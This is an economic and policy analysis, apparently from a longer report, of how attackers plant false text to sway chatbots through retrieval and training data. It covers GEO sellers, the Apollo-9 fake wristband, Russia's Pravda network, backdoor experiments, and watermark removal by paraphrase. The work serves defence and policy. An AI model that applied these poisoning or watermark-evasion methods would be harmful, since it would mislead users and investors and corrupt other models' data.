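If Wikipedia held each snapshot back for a day and applied the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, it would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes. A one-day delay makes almost no difference to a training corpus. The method is cheap and works because unpaid volunteers already check Wikipedia. Common Crawl has no such editors, and no trusted original to compare a page with.

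### Signatures and watermarks

The main standard for signed credentials is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A publisher's software calculates a hash of the content, adds a statement of who made it and how, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the content.

Signed credentials suit photographs better than prose because they are attached to the file, and a person who copies three paragraphs into another page doesn't copy the credentials. Text extraction software also drops them, so a developer would have to check the signatures before running it.

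A watermark is part of the wording. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", at every step. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the halves and count the green tokens. In a text of T tokens without a watermark, about half should be green. The detector calculates

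z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where G is the number of green tokens and z measures how far that number is above chance, in standard deviations.

If a watermark raises the green share to 60%, the 800-token water article would have about 480 green tokens and a z-score of 5.7. About one in 100 million unmarked texts of that length would score as high. A developer could therefore screen 3.15 billion such pages and wrongly flag only about 30, far fewer than any detector that works without a watermark would.

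A watermark is much harder to detect in a short comment. A watermarked comment of 50 tokens would have 30 green ones, giving a z of 1.4, and one in ten unmarked comments would score at least as high. Favouring green tokens more strongly would make the watermark easier to detect but the writing less natural. PLMJ's *The transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice on marking AI output recommends watermarks for free-form text of more than 200 characters. That is about 35 words, roughly the length of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted.

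An attacker can remove a watermark by having a different model rewrite the text, since that replaces many of the tokens. A developer that has a model rewrite web pages before training would destroy watermarks the same way, so it would have to check for them before rewriting.

Access to the detectors is another difficulty. According to PLMJ, one suggestion in the code is to limit text detectors to verified experts. This is probably sensible, because an attacker with a detector could keep revising a text until it passed. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that anyone checking for watermarks currently has to try each company's system in turn. With ten companies, screening Olmo 3's web pages would take 31.5 billion checks. Companies that sign the code have until 2 February 2027 to provide a shared way of finding the right detector.

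AI companies could also log what their models write and compare suspicious text with the log. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, a draft of the code offered this option for cases, such as text, where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable. Logging needs no mark in the text, but the company has to store its users' output or fingerprints of it, and rewriting the text can defeat logging too.

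### Legal duties to mark AI output

The European Union's AI Act has required marks on AI output since 2 August 2026. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain two duties that affect text. Companies that provide AI systems must make the output detectable by machine, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also label it visibly, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The review must cover the facts, not just the spelling. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

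A website in the EU that published a chatbot's article about lead in the water would therefore have to label or check it. DC Weekly's rewritten articles would also need machine-readable marks, because the rules cover paraphrases that change a text's style and meaning. The rules do not cover translations, grammar corrections or program code. They also do not apply to text generated and published before 2 August, which probably includes most of the AI text in Common Crawl's August archive.

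The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The duty to mark output covers a complete open-source chatbot but not a model released by itself. The European Commission only encourages developers of such models to build marking in. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, listed open-weight models among four areas where the code's second draft needed strengthening. Even a strict rule might achieve little, because an attacker who runs a model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

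Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The code had 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the list. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were the two cheapest writers in *VEX-Bench*. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act if they offer their systems in the EU, and may mark their output anyway, so a company's absence from the list does not mean that its text is unmarked.

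China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on chatbot text and hidden labels in file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. A service may provide text without the visible label if a user asks for it, but the service must make the user responsible for labelling the text and keep a log for at least six months. Like C2PA credentials, the hidden labels are lost when somebody copies the text.

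All these marks show who or what wrote a text, and most will come from companies and writers who obey the law, so they are a poor guide to which pages are false. They are useful for measuring how much of a corpus is machine-written, or for limiting how much of it comes from one model.

### False text from known sources

RT could sign every article it publishes, and every signature would be valid. A developer that distrusts RT could use the signatures to identify RT's articles, and nobody could impersonate the outlet. But the signature would disappear when another site republished the words under its own name, which is how the Pravda network works. A developer that blocks RT also loses its accurate reports, including routine ones about what Russian officials said.

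A reputable site with an open comment section poses a different problem, because trusting the site also means trusting text that its staff did not write. By Graf and colleagues' figures, about 0.8% of pages have comments and let visitors post without an account, which would be about 17 million pages in the October 2026 archive. Dropping them all would be wasteful, and Graf and colleagues suggest having the extraction software remove comments or filter them separately. This should add little to the cost of extraction, but on a forum such as Reddit, removing the comments would remove the main text.

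Provenance is least helpful when an honest publisher repeats a planted claim. If the county newspaper believes the water article and reports it in its own words, the newspaper's signature correctly identifies the newspaper but not who invented the story. An attacker may not need to fool anyone, since many sites publish press releases for a fee.

Carlini and colleagues consider accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. For text, the same rule would force an attacker to pay for more sites. It would also favour the Pravda network's stories, which appear on many sites, over a true small-town news report that appears on only one.

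### Small and new publishers

A corpus that admitted only approved sites would be much harder to poison, because an attacker would have to get text onto an established site instead of spending $100 on a new one. But if only 10 of the 50 true pages about the town's water were on approved sites, the model would lose the other 40 and might learn nothing from the 10 that remained.

Some publishers and reporters would lose more than others. Whoever compiles the list will probably know more about large English-language newspapers than about local sites in Latvian. A new newspaper has no reputation, however careful its reporters are, and could find it harder to build one if chatbots are never trained on its work. Signing also has drawbacks besides the price of the software, because people who report on a government that imprisons its critics may not be able to put their names to anything.

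A developer could instead use provenance to decide how much text to accept from a site. Suppose it accepts at most ten pages on any one subject from a site that nobody has investigated. An attacker who wants 2,000 articles about the town's water in the corpus would need at least 200 sites, which would cost $20,000 a year instead of $100. That would deter many attackers, though not a government. A new local newspaper would rarely reach the limit, and if it did, the developer could spend $15 to find out who runs it.

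## What attackers stand to gain

Whether a cost of $20,000 a year deters an attacker depends on how much the changed answers are worth to them. Companies that want their products recommended and governments that want their version of events repeated already pay to influence chatbots. The two groups differ in how long they can wait for results and how much proof of success they need.

### The attacker's decision

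An attacker can expect to gain

E = pV/(1 + r)^t − A

where p is the chance that the attack works, V is the value of the changed answers, t is the number of years until the answers change, and r is the yearly rate at which the attacker discounts later gains. A is the attacker's total cost, as before.

Suppose a shop would make an extra $1,000 a month if chatbots recommended its shoes. The table compares targeting what the chatbots retrieve with targeting their training data, using invented chances of success and a discount rate of 20%. The retrieval price is what one Chinese marketing firm quoted for a single search term. The training price assumes 2,000 documents at $1.27 each, the figure given earlier.

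| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $520 | $2,540 |
| Wait | About a week | One year |
| How long the effect lasts | Three months | One year |
| Value if it works | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Chance that it works | 50% | 5% |
| Expected gain | $980 | −$2,040 |

Training would break even only with about a 25% chance of success. Even then, the shop might have stopped selling those shoes before the model came out. A false story about a candidate likewise loses most of its value once voting ends.

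A government might value the changed answers at $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth about $8,300 after discounting, more than three times the cost.

### Why training is usually the worse target

Attackers may wait months to see any effect from planted text. The Motif 3 report came out five months after the model's training data ended. Many planted pages never reach a model, and DFRLab concludes that the results of poisoning vary greatly, often by chance.

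Attackers also have trouble telling whether false text planted in training data has worked. If they only want a chatbot to find the text through web search, they can test it the next day, but to check for an effect on training they have to question a new model with web search turned off. Even if the model repeats the false claim, that proves little, because it may have learned the claim from somebody else's page.

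Planting false text in training data has three advantages for an attacker who can wait. The first is that the effect may last. Blocking a site does not remove a claim that a model has already learned from it. The planted page also stays in Common Crawl's archives, so it may end up in any corpus later built from them.

One page can also reach many models, because developers reuse the same archives and filtered collections. A claim that a model learned in training is hard to trace, because the answer doesn't include a link to its source. NewsGuard used such links to connect some chatbot answers to Pravda.

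Ordinary advertising has already had this kind of lasting effect. DFRLab prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with the names of companies that had issued press releases through firms linked to Glassbridge. The model reliably produced one company's telephone number and web address. Nobody has shown that the company was trying to influence a language model.

A page published for retrieval may also end up in a training corpus at no extra cost to the attacker. Targeting training data can therefore be a poor investment by itself and still benefit someone who is already paying to influence search results.

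### The wristband that did not exist

Every March, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) airs a consumer rights programme that exposes dishonest businesses. In 2026 its targets included sellers of generative engine optimization (GEO). According to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, an industry insider made up a smart wristband called Apollo-9 at CCTV's request, with features including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life".

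The insider used a program, sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, that wrote and published reviews attributed to invented customers and experts. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband. Caixin Global reports more than ten fake articles, and City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that two models listed the wristband prominently when asked for smart health bracelets.

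This test was easy in one respect, because no true page about Apollo-9 contradicted the false ones, but the chatbots had plenty of real wristbands to recommend instead. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* also describes a real boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package. During that time, the manufacturer topped several AI assistants' lists of recommended boiler brands. The GEO firm had used AI to write articles and thousands of accounts to post them.

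China Media Project gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, by Lv, reports a quote matching the lower price for one keyword, with results promised within seven working days. At *VEX-Bench*'s average price, a dozen articles cost about 17 cents to write. Nearly all of the customer's money therefore goes to placing articles, maintaining accounts and the seller's profit.

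Customers also have to keep paying. The blogger aritang writes that one seller told CCTV it has to publish new material continually because AI algorithms update every week. The seller claimed more than 200 clients in its first year.

Another seller told CCTV that "every business loves it", and that businesses use the service while hoping their competitors won't. Sellers promise a place among the top three recommendations, but only three companies can have one. If ten boiler makers all pay, at least seven won't get a place. Most might be better off if nobody could buy the service, but each has a reason to pay as long as the others can.

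### How large the trade is

The size of the market is very uncertain. Lv cites an estimate by iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research firm, that China's GEO industry was worth 34.9 billion yuan in 2025, or $5.1 billion. Another published estimate is 2.9 billion yuan, a twelfth as much. The difference may come from what each counts as GEO.

Forecasts for the world market disagree even more. iiMedia expects it to reach $266.3 billion by 2030. Global Info Research, cited by Caixin Global, forecasts $7.3 billion by 2031, less than the $11.3 billion iiMedia reports for 2025.

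If every customer paid the top price of 32,800 yuan each quarter, revenue of 34.9 billion yuan would require about 266,000 customers, and the lower estimate would require about 22,000. Either number is possible in an economy as large as China's, and large companies may pay far more than these prices, so this rough calculation doesn't show which estimate is right. Both estimates probably include honest work, such as making a company's accurate product pages easier for chatbots to read, so neither measures spending on false text alone.

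### Misleading investors

A changed answer can be worth much more to a publicly traded company. In August 2026, Caixin Global reported that such companies meet public relations firms and GEO sellers before publishing their earnings. The sellers find out how chatbots answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then write material that supports the company's preferred account and place it on sites the chatbots draw from. Some campaigns suppress bad news, and others plant damaging claims about competitors.

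A GEO executive told Caixin that sellers guarantee the tailored version of a company's earnings will reach 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about them. This figure is a sales promise, not a measurement. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter. If it raised the value of a 10-billion-yuan company by 0.1%, the gain would be 10 million yuan, 200 times the quarterly price.

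Attackers who want to mislead investors about earnings would obviously target retrieval rather than training data, because investors ask about earnings within hours or days of their release. Caixin nevertheless cites the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment as evidence of how easily a few pages can distort a chatbot's answers. That experiment planted a backdoor during training, so it doesn't show how many pages it takes to mislead a chatbot that searches the web.

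### Who runs the Pravda network

The best-documented government-aligned operation is the Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 connected sites in three groups. The oldest group dates from 2013 and carries mostly local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. The second appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and targets Russian speakers there. The third, made up of five "Pravda" sites for readers in Western countries, followed in 2023.

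None of the sites publishes original reporting. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where necessary. The translations can be poor. One French article turned the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "Colonne", the French word for "column".

In a second report, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had been running news sites since at least 2013. With help from the Finnish company CheckFirst, DFRLab confirmed the connection in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). Archived pages of two early sites displayed TigerWeb's logo.

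VIGINUM suggested that TigerWeb might be working for a client, but could not identify the client. It also found technical similarities with Inforos, a network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not establish a direct link.

### How much the network publishes

The American Sunlight Project estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. It counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, then scaled the result up to 97 sites and a full year. News reports often give this estimate as the network's output in 2024. Axios, for example, reported that the network published that many articles "last year".

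One of the ten sites supplied more than half the articles in the sample, so the estimate is very rough. It may also be too low for activity in early 2025, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. One of those, the site aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

However, 3.6 million is probably too high a figure for 2024. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* (2025), written with CheckFirst, counted about 3.7 million articles by April 2025, including those from 2023 and early 2025. Researchers cited in Briefly's *Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda* put the 2024 average at about 6,000 a day, or about 2.2 million for the year.

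In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reported a more recent total of more than 5.8 million articles by November 2025. The table converts these figures to daily rates.

| Period | Articles a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | 1,700 | VIGINUM's count for the five Pravda sites |
| 2024 | 6,000 | Average in Briefly |
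| January to February 2025 | 10,000 | American Sunlight Project's estimate |
| May 2025 | Up to 23,000 | Peak in Briefly |
| April to November 2025 | 9,800 | Difference between DFRLab's and ISD's totals |

The last row assumes that DFRLab and ISD counted the same sites. If they did, the May 2025 rate of 23,000 articles a day was a peak and not the usual rate.

### Are language models the intended audience?

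The American Sunlight Project argued that the network seemed built for machines because it served people badly. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped the text, and scrolling sometimes failed. RT, by contrast, spends money to make its sites pleasant to use. The American site received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

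The sites suit crawlers better. DFRLab found that the main English site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy to copy. The Pravda sites appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, telling a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". The remark shows that the idea of influencing AI training was circulating in Moscow, but not that TigerWeb was acting on it.

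DFRLab now considers it almost certain that the Pravda network aims to shape the answers of some language models. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* describes the effort as successful.

There is also evidence that the sites were meant for other audiences. TigerWeb's founder was registering news sites in bulk nearly a decade before ChatGPT, including 25 on one day in December 2013. VIGINUM thought the search optimisation was meant to reach a wide audience, and found that the French site could top Google's results for unusual queries about current events. Republishing banned Russian media under new addresses is a benefit in itself, whether it reaches people or programs.

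DFRLab also found that publication surged around elections and major news, such as the European Parliament elections in June 2024. This timing would matter for reaching human readers and for retrieval, but hardly at all for training. But the surges are weak evidence of a plan, because a network that copies other outlets will publish more whenever they do.

The Pravda network reaches people mostly through other sites. ISD found 919 outside sites that had linked to Pravda articles in a year. It examined one page from each of the 303 sites in English, and 81% of those pages treated Pravda as credible. They included pages from *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. ISD warns that search engines may count even a critical link as a sign that a page is worth showing.

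Poor design is also to be expected from a cheap operation that nobody checks carefully. If TigerWeb is trying to influence training, its method is inefficient, because it posts the same English articles on dozens of sites and developers remove duplicates. The network most likely began as propaganda for people and search engines, and language models later became an additional audience. The American Sunlight Project lists saturating the internet and making claims familiar through repetition as other possible motives, and says all of them could be true at once.

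### Why a government might pay without proof

The clearest evidence that Russian operators want to influence AI comes from 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, described in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). One plan covers a 200,000-page reference site for Germany and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The disinformation researcher Thomas Rid assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

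No outsider can train six commercial models a month on demand. The planners may have meant retrieval, or may have wanted a target they could report as met.

The agency's other reports also measure activity and attention. According to VSquare, the agency claimed its bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Baker and Bengani describe an assessment of a false story that the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France. The assessment put the story's views at 10.6 million, about 2 million of them from posts by the agency's own contractors. In a leaked chat, Pashinyan's denial was treated as a success. Pashinyan then won the June 2026 election decisively.

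A contractor paid to produce such numbers has little reason to test whether anyone changed their mind, and the official who approved the money may not want to find out. Foreign warnings about the operation can help both, because the warnings look like independent evidence that it works. For example, a finding that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in a third of their answers would help justify next year's budget.

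The spending may also be reasonable. Nobody has published the Pravda network's budget, but writing 3.6 million articles from scratch would cost about $52,000 at *VEX-Bench*'s average price, and copying and translating them probably costs less. If staff and servers brought the total to $500,000 a year, a government that valued success at $50 million would break even with a 1% chance of achieving it. The articles also serve search engines and human readers, so their effect on AI doesn't have to justify the whole cost.

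### Penalties and exposure

Filters lower the attacker's chance of success, while penalties raise the expected cost by the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a GEO campaign earns a company 50,000 yuan after expenses and the authorities catch one company in 50, a fine would have to exceed 2.5 million yuan to make the campaign unprofitable on average.

Penalties in China seem to be much lower so far. The Star reported after the CCTV broadcast that China had no regulation specific to GEO. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, argued that GEO could count as disguised advertising under existing law, which requires advertisements to be identifiable. China Daily reported warnings from regulators and experts. In August, Caixin Global reported that the definition of GEO abuse, liability for it and the penalties were still unsettled.

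A court in Hangzhou has punished a related business, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled*. Two companies ran AI tools that wrote fake product recommendations for a social media platform. The court found unfair competition and ordered them to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages. If the seller with 200 clients sold each of them one keyword for one quarter at the lowest price, it would take in 720,000 yuan. Damages of that size would cost it about a seventh of that revenue, and an order to stop would cost it much more.

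Acting against sellers is probably more efficient than pursuing their customers, because closing one firm could end hundreds of campaigns. Anderson and colleagues similarly advise going after the few gangs behind much of cybercrime. But the software is also for sale, so some customers could run their campaigns themselves.

Most chatbots' answers soon described Apollo-9 as fake, but some users still received recommendations for it the day after the broadcast. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot has several layers of filtering and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. These measures may reduce the value of GEO, but correcting answers about one well-known fake does little to stop other sellers.

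Governments are harder to punish. In 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that the network was still publishing on more than 150 sites in over 80 languages. The EU relies on individual member states to block sites, and operators can move to new addresses. RT, for example, registered a substitute domain in March 2022 that people in the EU could still open in 2026.

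Such an operation loses little when its accounts are shut down. The American Sunlight Project found that 29 of the X accounts that Pravda sites linked to were suspended or disabled, leaving 12 that worked. Even at $1.24 each, the highest price calculated earlier for a working Facebook account, 29 replacements would cost $36. The remaining accounts had a median of 20 followers, so the network had not lost a large audience either.

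Web hosts can remove whole sites, but they may act too late. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, all registered in January 2026. Their host suspended them on 9 June, two days after the election.

Exposure did not stop the Pravda network from growing. VIGINUM described five Pravda domains in February 2024, and a year later the American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and subdomains. But exposure gave developers a list of addresses to block, which lowers the chance that the network's text will reach a model. Exposure could be far more expensive for a company caught feeding false information to investors, because it can't replace its name for $100 and its share price could fall.

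## Who pays for screening, and why too little may be bought

French taxpayers paid for VIGINUM's investigation of the Pravda sites, but once it had published the sites' addresses, developers everywhere could block them at almost no cost. A published check of a false claim is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and its provider cannot easily keep anyone from using it. The checker bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others, so people do less checking than would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

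Suppose it would cost $50,000 to discover a campaign that plants false stories about tap water in hundreds of towns. If the campaign succeeds, each of ten developers loses $20,000 in customers and repairs, and the public loses $1 million. A developer that paid for the investigation alone would spend $50,000 to save $20,000, so none of them pays for it, even though it would save the ten developers $200,000 in total.

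Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies to keep what they learn from checking to themselves, as an advantage over competitors. One company then repeats errors that another has already found.

This argument applies only to screening that mostly benefits other people, such as finding campaigns, auditing web archives and verifying obscure claims. Developers buy quality filters for their own benefit, because the filters are cheap and reduce the computing they need.

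*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives a rule for when checking a document is worthwhile. A reader can verify the document, trust it or ignore it, and verifying is the best choice only if

c/V < ρ < 1 − c/D

where c is the cost of the check, ρ is the chance that the document is right, V is the value of a right one and D is the damage from trusting a wrong one. If c is more than VD/(V + D), verifying is never the best choice. Suppose a page about the town's water is worth 10 cents to a developer if it is true and costs the developer $1 if it is false. Then no check costing more than about 9 cents is worthwhile, and *VEX-Bench*'s agent costs 18. If the townspeople's gains and losses raise these sums to $10 and $100, the limit rises to about $9. The 18-cent check is then worth buying unless the page is almost certainly true or almost certainly false.

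### What good writing used to show

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad used cars ("lemons") can drive good ones off the market. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and then the price buyers offer. In Akerlof's example, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. But at any price, the average car for sale is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys one.

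In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described a solution in which able workers prove their ability by doing something that costs them less than it costs others. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If reaching that level costs able workers 0.75 and others 1.5, only the able workers gain by studying, so employers can identify them by their education even if it teaches them nothing useful.

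Polished prose used to work in a similar way, because a careful, well-informed person could produce it with less effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the change on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs. Before language models were common, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved the applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. In a simulation without written applications, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

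In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference among recent papers that showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely to among AI-assisted papers. The data end in June 2024, and the researchers identified AI assistance from abstracts alone, so they probably misclassified some papers.

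A quality filter that rewards fluent explanation relies on the same broken signal. Other signals may still work. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) presents a theory in which able workers still stand out when anyone can buy AI output, because they can meet a higher standard more easily than less able workers. For a publisher, the higher standard might be a long record of accurate reports, which an attacker cannot produce quickly.

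Akerlof's problem also affects publishers who license their text. If a developer can't tell which articles somebody has checked, it will pay the same price for checked and unchecked articles, so a careful publisher earns nothing extra to cover the cost of checking. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) gives dealers' guarantees as one remedy in used-car markets. A text licence could similarly guarantee a refund for false articles. Free web pages have no price to lower, so the problem affects them only indirectly, through what publishers can earn elsewhere.

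### A model of information pollution

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) combines these ideas in a three-stage mathematical model. First, a platform decides how strictly to moderate and how widely to show good and poor content. Producers then decide how much of each to make. Finally, consumers see an unreliable sign of quality and decide whether to pay to check it.

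Zhang and Zhang's main assumption is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, is above 1 for poor content, where AI replaces people, and below 1 for good content, where it only assists them. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, producers use about σ% more AI for each hour of human work.

A 1% fall in the price of AI lowers the cost of content by a percentage equal to AI's share of that cost. With the values Zhang and Zhang chose for their simulation, AI accounts for 88% of the cost of poor content and 27% of the cost of good content. Halving the price of AI would make poor content 46% cheaper and good content only 16% cheaper.

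Their proof that poor content always benefits more has a gap. The assumption guarantees that as AI gets cheaper, AI's share of the cost rises for poor content and falls for good content, but not that the share was higher for poor content to begin with. The result must therefore hold once AI is cheap enough, but it may not hold at higher prices.

The model identifies three market failures and a remedy for each:

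| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Producers of poor content do not pay for the harm it does | A tax equal to the harm |
| Platform | The platform profits from attention to poor content | A legal duty to consider users' welfare as well as profit |
| Verification | People who check content are not paid for helping others | Compulsory provenance standards |

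The tax would be difficult to collect. A tax office would have to identify the false pages, which is the expensive task everyone else is avoiding, and TigerWeb would be unlikely to file a return. The simulation also provides only weak support for combining the remedies. The joint policy raised welfare by 2.3%, the most of any policy, but it reduced the share of attention going to poor content only from 77% to 75%. Each of the other policies cut it to 66% or less.

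### Does AI only assist skilled work?

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the assumption about good content. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers work. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that X users across the political spectrum rated Community Notes written by a language model more highly than notes written by people, though the model sometimes proposed unnecessary notes.

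Neither result measures σ. Agents that produce a lot of research may still depend on people to direct them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system on X in which AI drafts notes and people rate them and suggest revisions. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI agents still fall short of human experts at fact-checking. In *NewsBench* (2026), an AI judge agreed only moderately with experts and tended to reject claims they had accepted. But when senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements, they found that in 60% of them the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity.

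If AI does replace people in good work, the model's result becomes weaker. Suppose σ for good content were 1.5, the same as for poor content, with everything else unchanged. Halving the price of AI would then make good content 33% cheaper instead of 16%. Poor content would still benefit more, but if AI kept getting cheaper, both costs would eventually fall at nearly the same rate. The model's conclusion that cheaper AI makes society worse off would no longer necessarily follow. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a rival model in which cheaper AI makes society worse off only if the pollution does enough harm. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents another, which allows AI content to be better than human content.

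### When the reader is a training pipeline

Zhang and Zhang's model covers people reading content on a platform, and a developer collecting training text has different incentives. A platform can earn advertising money from a false article about lead in the water, but a developer earns nothing from having it in its corpus and may lose customers if a chatbot repeats it. One check by the developer can also protect millions of users who would otherwise each have to check the answer. Developers should therefore screen more than the model would predict for a platform.

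Developers may still screen too little, because customers can't see how well the training data was checked. Someone who asks about the town's water and gets a wrong answer may never find out. Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, so even an expert buyer might have chosen one. Chatbots are a little like Akerlof's used cars, whose buyers can't tell good ones from bad, so a developer that spends heavily on verification can't easily charge more for it. Wrong answers that do come to light may also damage trust in all chatbots, not just the one that gave them.

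Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, describe an AI company's choice between true and false output. The company moves towards true output when

y(R + L) + zF(1 + a) > C

where y is the share of users who rely on the output, R is what the company earns when they rely on true output, and L is the damage to its reputation from false output. On the regulator's side, z is the chance of regulation, F is the reward for complying and aF is the fine for not complying. C is the extra cost of true output. If users rarely notice false answers, L is small and the company has less reason to pay C. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor the market is enough alone. In the formula, however, either could be enough if it were strong enough, so the conclusion depends on the values.

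A developer also doesn't pay for the harm its chatbot does to other developers' data. People post its false answers online, where crawlers collect them for the next corpus. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop and find that errors die out only if

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

Here δ is the share of errors that people's checking removes in each period, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, α is how strongly people amplify errors by repeating them, and κ is the share of AI errors that filters remove before the output reaches people. Suppose μ is 50% and α is 1.4. If people's checking removes 10% of errors, filters have to remove at least 18% of AI's errors. If people become less careful and remove only 5%, filters have to remove at least 29%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how, when the public does less unpaid checking,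 somebody can have to pay for more filtering.

### Large laboratories, open projects and small languages

Suppose a team that looks for campaigns to plant false text costs $200,000 a year. A laboratory with 500 million users would pay 0.04 cents per user. It would also have a reputation to protect and staff who could use the findings. But it would have little reason to publish them. It may also concentrate on subjects that bring bad publicity or affect many customers, which are unlikely to include one town's water supply.

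The same team would cost the Allen Institute for AI about 7% of what it spent on computing to train Olmo 3 32B. An open project like this one earns little or nothing from the companies that use its data, although its filtering can protect every model trained on that data. Similarly, one improvement to NVIDIA's filters would have improved most of the Motif 3 corpus. Money spent on open data may therefore do more good than the same amount spent inside one laboratory. However, attackers can study open filters, as Graf and colleagues did with those behind Dolma 3.

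A developer whose language has a million speakers would pay at least 20 cents per user for the team. It also has less text, so it loses more each time a filter wrongly drops a good page. Attackers need fewer false pages to dominate a subject in that language, and a large foreign laboratory has few customers to lose there. Private spending is most likely to fall short in languages this small. Public money already supports some of the work. Tilde, the Latvian company behind TildeOpen, trained the model on a European supercomputer with computing time it won in a European Commission competition.

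### Sharing the defence

Sharing the cost would solve the ten developers' problem, since each would pay $5,000 to avoid losing $20,000. Email providers have shared costs this way for decades. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, maintains block lists that small users can consult for free, while large commercial users pay. An equivalent for training data could charge the big laboratories and give the list free to open projects and developers working in small languages.

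Parts of such a system already exist. TildeOpen's developers used the EU's sanctions list and research on the Pravda network to choose sites to exclude. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl helps anyone who trains on the archive. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to a downloading program, and it protects everyone who uses that program. Common Crawl could also attach warnings to suspicious pages without deleting them. Each developer could then decide what to drop, and historians could still study the propaganda.

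Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay independent auditors to test widely used AI systems and publish what they find. They also propose a standard format for reporting failures, so that one company can use another's reports. These audits would also help with the used-car problem, because customers could compare how often different chatbots repeat planted claims.

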